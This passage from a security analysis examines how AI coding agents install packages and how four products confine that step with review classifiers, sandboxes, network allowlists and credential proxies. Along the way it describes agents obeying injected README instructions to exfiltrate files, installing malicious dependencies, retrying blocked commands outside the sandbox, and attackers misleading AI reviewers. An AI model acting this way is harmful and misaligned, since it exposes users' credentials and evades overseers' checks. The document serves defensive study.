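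According to OpenAI's summary, the reviewer blocks leaks of private data, searches for credentials, destructive actions and lasting damage to security settings. The summary includes no specific rule about listed dependencies. The reviewer receives the output of earlier tool calls, which Claude Code leaves out of its classifier requests. It may therefore be able to identify which line of a README led to an install, but a hostile README could also influence it.

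According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, commands on the user's allowlist run immediately, other commands run in a sandbox if they can, and the rest go to a classifier. Cursor's *Run modes* adds that the classifier can read a script before judging the command that runs it, but can still make mistakes.

A person's approval can also outlast the situation that justified it. GitHub's *Allowing tools* explains that Copilot CLI users can approve a shell command for a whole repository and not be asked again. An install command approved this way may later install different packages if someone changes the manifest.

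*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives figures from OpenAI's own use of the system. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. The reviewer approved 713 of those and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases, so three reached a person.

In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection. Neither figure is specific to wrong package names or untrusted registries. Trębacz and colleagues also found that attackers could sometimes mislead the reviewer into approving a command, and they do not expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees.

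Review by a model takes time and sometimes costs money. Each separate request from Claude Code to its classifier delays the command and, on some accounts, counts towards the customer's usage.

### Nine real alarms among 509

Few of the packages people install are malicious, so even an accurate check raises mostly false alarms. Suppose agents make 100,000 installs, 10 of them malicious, and a check catches 90% of the malicious ones but wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. The check would raise 9 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so about one alarm in 57 would be correct. It would also miss one malicious install.

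The 0.5% comes from Bagmar and Saraf's test on popular packages, and the 90% is close to their result of ten out of eleven. The share of malicious installs is an assumption. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Assumption | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| The check catches every malicious install | 10 | 500 | 2.0% |
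| The check wrongly flags only 0.05% of harmless installs | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 100 of the installs are malicious, not 10 | 90 | 500 | 15% |

Cutting false alarms by 90% makes each alarm about eight times as likely to be real. Catching the malicious installs that a check still misses would barely change that likelihood. Alarms are also more likely to be real on unfamiliar projects, where malicious installs are probably more common than in a company's own code.

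A person who reviews all 509 alarms will dismiss about 56 false ones for every real one. Dismissing every alarm unread would be right 98% of the time, so reviewers would soon learn to do it. If they did no better than the testers in Anthropic's study, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, they would stop about one of the nine attacks the check had found. They might do better, because an alarm includes a reason and an ordinary permission prompt often doesn't. The check would still help reviewers a great deal, because without it they would have to review every install, and only one package in 10,000 would be malicious.

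A fixed rule that blocks all 509 installs stops the nine attacks even if nobody is watching. It also makes about one in 200 harmless installs fail until someone makes an exception.

False alarms should become less frequent over time, because a fixed rule gives the same result for the same package. The name test will flag tomli whenever an agent installs it, so one exception for tomli removes that false alarm permanently. Bagmar and Saraf's result suggests that a team using only the most popular packages would need about five such exceptions per thousand packages, few enough for a person to investigate each one properly. If the harness instead asks for approval every time an agent installs tomli, the person has to give the same answer each time, which can teach them to approve without looking.

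The exceptions then become the weak point. An agent that can add its own exceptions may treat a block as another setup error and remove it, just as it might approve an npm script or set a waiting period to zero. So someone other than the agent has to control the exceptions, and the list has to be stored outside the project, where an attacker who edits the project's files cannot change it.

A blocked agent may also look for another way to install the package. After a denial, OpenAI's system instructs Codex not to seek the same result through a workaround. A check that covers only one install command has no such safeguard, and an agent could get past it by trying a different command.

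Fixed rules work best for questions with definite answers, such as how old a release is or which registry it comes from. They are less suited to deciding whether a project needs an unfamiliar package, because that depends on what the developer is trying to build.

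## What can a sandbox contain during setup?

A sandbox can limit the damage from a harmful package that no check recognised before it ran. With the right limits, it can keep a malicious install from reaching the user's credentials or contacting the attacker. But setup is hard to confine, because it needs downloads and sometimes passwords or administrator rights. Codex and GitHub Copilot's cloud agent both give setup wider internet access than the work that follows. A sandbox also can't guarantee that files taken out of it are safe.

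### Files, network and credentials

Limits on writing stop install code from changing programs and settings outside the project. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes this as a way to keep a hijacked Claude from altering sensitive system files. Limits on reading keep install code away from private files, but a sandbox may not include them. With Claude Code's shell sandbox turned on, a command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. By default, it can still read almost the whole computer, including credential files, according to Anthropic. Under that default, the fake torchtriton package could still have read the login keys it stole.

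Network limits stop code from sending out what it has read or downloading more malware. Claude Code's sandbox routes connections through a proxy, a program that checks each requested site against a list of allowed sites, which starts empty. With such a limit, the axios install script could not have downloaded its remote-control program unless the attacker's site was on the list.

Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send out any login keys it can read. Without file limits, it could tamper with other parts of the system to gain network access.

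Kao and colleagues observed an agent program called OpenDevin obey a planted README instruction to send out a private file. A network limit on its container, an isolated environment on the same machine, blocked the transfer. Kao and colleagues call this a capability gap, not a security gap, because the agent tried to send the file. That is a fair description of the agent, but the sandbox did provide security, since it kept the file private even after the agent followed the instruction. Real setup usually has to download packages, so it can't rely on a complete network block.

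A list of allowed sites is weaker than a complete block because many popular sites let anyone upload data. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad address such as github.com can let attackers steal data. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* advises against allowing every Amazon storage address in a region for the same reason. But according to Anthropic, the default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions allows everything under amazonaws.com, presumably because many legitimate downloads come from there.

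Keeping credentials out of the environment protects them even if the other limits fail. Some products hide credentials only from the model. Cursor replaces what it calls runtime secrets with a placeholder in the agent's tool results and chat, but it still loads them as environment variables, so a package's install script could read them.

Claude Code's cloud sessions can keep the real key outside the machine, where a proxy adds it to requests for particular sites. Installation code that runs during the session cannot copy the key, but it might still be able to use it until the session ends. OpenAI similarly recommends that developers who build their own agents use a credential broker that adds secrets to approved requests.

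Even a hidden credential can do harm if it grants too much access. The proxy that handles GitHub access for Claude Code's cloud sessions accepts API requests only for repositories attached to the session. This would hinder a worm like Mini Shai-Hulud, which went through every repository the victim could reach. But the proxy does not limit which branches the session can change, so Anthropic refers users to GitHub's branch protection.

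### From one command to a whole machine

A sandbox can enclose a single command, the whole agent or an entire machine. Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses the operating system to confine shell commands and any processes they start. It does not confine Claude Code's file-editing tools or its hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at set moments such as the start of a session. Running Claude Code in a container confines those too.

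According to Anthropic, a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating-system core, gives the strongest separation. For agents that work without human oversight, NVIDIA recommends a virtual machine with limited outgoing network access and little access to company or user data. NVIDIA considers containers on the developer's own machine less effective. Any sandbox may have flaws, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall around Copilot's cloud agent.

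A simpler danger is that the sandbox is not running. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and does not work directly on Windows. If a user turns it on but the machine lacks a required component, Claude Code by default runs commands outside the sandbox. Administrators can make the program refuse to start instead. Misconfiguration can have the same effect, as in the Mythos 5 incident, where the test environment was supposed to be offline but was not.

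### Why setup is hard to confine

Setup needs some of the access that a sandbox is meant to remove. If a user turns off the network for a Claude Code cloud environment, package installs fail. Allowing access only to package registries fixes this, but those registries also carried the malicious releases of axios and LiteLLM. This restriction can still stop downloaded malware from contacting other sites.

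A sandbox also cannot discard everything an install wrote, because later steps need the installed packages. The package folder is usually inside the project, where the agent must be able to write.

Private packages also require secrets. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex scheme for operations requiring secret access after "setup" runs*, a user describes the lack of a safe way to use secrets after setup as "an almost immediate blocker" for projects with private dependencies. The agent may need to update a private package partway through its work, after Codex has removed the secrets. The user suggests letting the agent call a separate, sandboxed install script that has the secrets.

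In Claude Code's cloud version, by contrast, the user's setup script runs before the session receives its environment variables, and the proxy does not add keys to the script's requests. A script that needs a registry password would have to contain it, and Anthropic notes that anyone who uses the environment can read the script.

Some setup steps need elevated rights. Claude Code's cloud setup scripts run as root, the Linux account with full control of the machine, so that they can install system software. This is less dangerous on a temporary virtual machine than on a laptop. On a developer's own machine, Docker, a common program for running containers, does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so the user has to exempt Docker commands, which then run with the user's full access. Anthropic warns that if an exempted command takes instructions from a file in the project folder, Claude can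 write that file and then run it outside the sandbox.

When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. In manual mode, the user must approve the retry unless an existing rule allows the command. In auto mode, the classifier reviews it. An agent could therefore treat a sandbox block as just another setup error, but users can turn these retries off.

### How four products treat setup in the cloud

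All four products offer cloud versions in which setup can run before the agent starts work. The table shows the defaults. The Copilot entries are for sessions that run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs.

| Product | Network during setup | Network during later work | Secrets during setup | Secrets during later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Same as later work | Package registries and a list of other common sites | None of the environment's stored secrets | Environment variables, plus keys that a proxy adds outside the machine |
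| Codex | Full access | None | The environment's secrets | None |
| Copilot cloud agent | No firewall | Firewall that allows package registries and some other sites | Secrets configured for agents | The same secrets |
| Cursor | No separate limit documented | Full access | Build secrets, and identity tokens that install scripts can request | Environment variables and runtime secrets |

Codex therefore gives setup more network access and more secrets than later work. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that the agent is offline by default because of risks that include prompt injection, leaks of code or secrets, and malware. A fixed setup script avoids some of these risks because hostile text on a web page cannot add a command to it, but it does not protect against malicious packages.

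Users who want Codex to have internet access after setup can restrict it to chosen sites and to requests that fetch data. This would make it harder for malicious code to upload files, although a fetch request can still send out a little information. The restriction applies only while the agent is working, so setup scripts still have full internet access.

Copilot's setup steps have more network access than its agent but receive the same secrets. According to GitHub, the firewall covers only processes that the agent starts with its shell tool, so it doesn't cover the setup steps. GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* says both the setup steps and the agent receive the secrets configured for Copilot as environment variables. Neither receives the secrets that the repository uses for its other automated jobs.

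GitHub recommends fixed setup steps mainly because they are more reliable. GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* explains that Copilot can find dependencies by trial and error, but that this can be slow and may fail completely for private packages. If one of the fixed steps fails, Copilot skips the rest and starts work anyway. It may then install the missing packages itself, this time behind the firewall.

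The firewall does not cover the setup steps, so it matters more who can edit them. By default, anyone with write access to the repository can change the file that defines them, although the steps do not run until the file is on the main branch. GitHub suggests requiring approval from particular people for such changes. Without that requirement, an attacker with stolen write access, like those behind Miasma, could add a step that runs with the agent's secrets and no firewall.

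Copilot's firewall does not work on Windows or on machines that companies run themselves, so users on those systems go without it at every stage and have to set up their own network controls. Elsewhere, the firewall also helps with detection, because when it blocks a connection, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it.

Claude Code gives the setup script the same network access as later work but fewer secrets, which is the safest of the four defaults for that script. This advantage disappears if the agent installs packages during the session, because any command it runs then can read the environment variables.

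Cursor's cloud agents run every terminal command automatically and have open internet access by default. Users can restrict the network to a list of sites, and Whitmore, Wetterau and Bradford write that teams can now do this separately for each environment. Build secrets are available only while Docker builds the environment, so the running agent never has them. But Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup* says that install scripts can request identity tokens from the same place as the agent. A company can accept these short-lived tokens instead of a password, for example to let the agent into its cloud services. A malicious package could therefore request a token during installation and use whatever access the company has granted.

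On the user's own machine, Codex's sandbox is on by default, while Claude Code users have to turn theirs on. Both protect some settings inside the project. Codex makes its own settings folder and Git's data read-only, and Claude Code's sandbox also protects the settings of VS Code and another family of editors. Miasma added files for several tools, so someone who uses more than one agent can't assume that either sandbox protects all of their settings.

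### The same install under four arrangements

NVIDIA researchers tested a harmful install on Cursor's desktop agent in 2025. They created a fake Python library and wrote a bug report with instructions to run a command that downloaded code. Cursor refused and warned the user. The researchers then proposed adding a malicious package to the library's dependencies. When a user asked Cursor to review the proposed changes, it installed the dependencies to test the changes, and the package gave the researchers control of the machine.

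Suppose a similar package also steals login keys, adds a program that runs when the computer starts, and changes a file in the project. The next table applies if the sandboxes work as intended and the attacker's server is not on any list of allowed sites. The two middle rows use Claude Code's default file limits.

| Arrangement | What the package can reach | What survives afterwards |
|---|---|---|
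| No sandbox | Everything the user can open, and the attacker's server | Stolen keys, remote control, the start-up program, the changed file and the installed package |
| Limited files | Everything the user can read, and the attacker's server | Stolen keys, the changed file and the installed package |
| Limited files and network | Everything the user can read, but not the attacker's server | The changed file and the installed package |
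| Disposable virtual machine without secrets, with open network access | A copy of the project, and the attacker's server | The attacker's copy of the project, and any harmful files that someone takes out |

Without a sandbox, even after uninstalling the package, the user has to replace every key it could have read and look for programs it left behind.

Limiting where the package can write prevents it from installing the start-up program but doesn't prevent the theft. The user could prevent the theft too by blocking access to the key files and removing secret environment variables. Claude Code has settings for both but no built-in list of what to protect, so the user has to name each item. Any remote-control program would run inside the sandbox and could do no more than the install command that started it.

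Adding a network limit keeps the stolen keys on the machine, but the protection may be temporary because the malicious package is still in the project folder. If the developer later runs the project outside the sandbox, the package can read the keys again and send them. Sandboxing only the installation would therefore do little against LiteLLM-style malware, which runs whenever the user starts Python.

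The disposable machine protects the user's keys without a list of allowed sites because it holds no keys to steal. An attacker would also gain nothing by copying open-source code, but private source code may be valuable, so a machine running a private project's setup would also need network limits.

### Separating download, installation and use

The four products separate setup from later work, but their setup steps usually download packages and run the packages' code together, with the same access. A stricter arrangement would have three stages.

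The first stage would download packages without running any of their code. It would need access to the registries and perhaps a password for a private one. The automatic checks on package names, sources and ages would also run in this stage. The second stage would install the downloaded files without access to the network or any secrets, so a malicious install script could not steal secrets or send data out. In the third stage, the agent would use the installed packages with only the access its task required.

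Docker builds in Cursor show why the first two stages need to be separate. A user can make a registry password available to a single build step. If that step both downloads and installs packages, any install script it runs can read the password. If it only downloads them, the install scripts run later, without access to the password.

The separation makes some packages harder to install. Some Python source packages run code to determine their dependencies, so the download stage would have to reject them or handle them in a separate sandbox. An install script that fetches another file would fail in the second stage unless the user supplied the file in advance or made an exception.

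Claude Code partly applies this idea to single commands. When the sandbox is on in auto mode, Claude has to list any extra sites a command needs, and the classifier reviews the list together with the command. Approval lasts only while that command runs, so access to a registry doesn't stay open for the rest of the session. However, an install script that runs as part of the command can use the same sites.

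Three stages would let the user give the third stage much less access than setup needs. For example, an agent that edits code and runs tests offline could work without a connection to the registries or a registry password. A malicious package could still do harm, because its code could run in the third stage.

### Harm that leaves a clean environment

A malicious package installed during setup may carry over into later cloud sessions, even if each one starts on a newly created machine. After the setup script finishes, Claude Code's cloud service saves a copy of the disk, including the package, and starts later sessions from it for about seven days. Cursor does something similar with what it calls Builds.

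Saving the disk also has a security benefit, because it reduces the number of installs. If a team starts 50 sessions in a week, a saved disk might let the setup script install the packages once instead of 50 times. The team is then less likely to install a malicious release that is available for only three hours. But if the one install happens during those three hours, all 50 sessions may start with the malware.

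Rebuilding removes the malware only if the new setup does not install it again. Claude Code users can force a rebuild by changing the setup script or the list of allowed sites. Cursor users can create a new Build, but Cursor notes that the install script may run on a previously prepared disk. Cursor deletes saved disks after 90 days without use, and users cannot delete them on demand.

Harm can also escape the sandbox through the files an agent changes, because a coding session produces changes that someone will run elsewhere. Anthropic cautions that anything running in a sandbox with write access to the project can still alter its code. A changed source file runs with the developer's permissions once the developer starts the project. Changed configuration can take effect even sooner, as with the settings files that Miasma used. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed session able to write Claude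 Code's configuration could add hooks or permissions that apply outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code starts.

Some protections against this depend on when a file appears. Anthropic also offers a separate tool that puts the whole Claude Code process in a sandbox. On Linux, the set of protected files is fixed when the tool starts, so it does not cover a repository that the agent creates or copies later. Anthropic therefore advises Linux users to review anything the session created and the folders they left writable.

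A reviewer can check text far more easily than a folder of installed packages, which may contain thousands of files. It is safer to take only the source changes, the manifest and the lockfile out of the sandbox and discard the rest. The reviewer can then look for unexpected packages and settings before anyone runs the project. However, people often skip reading these changes, and if the lockfile records the malicious release, a developer who installs from it will run the same package again outside the sandbox.
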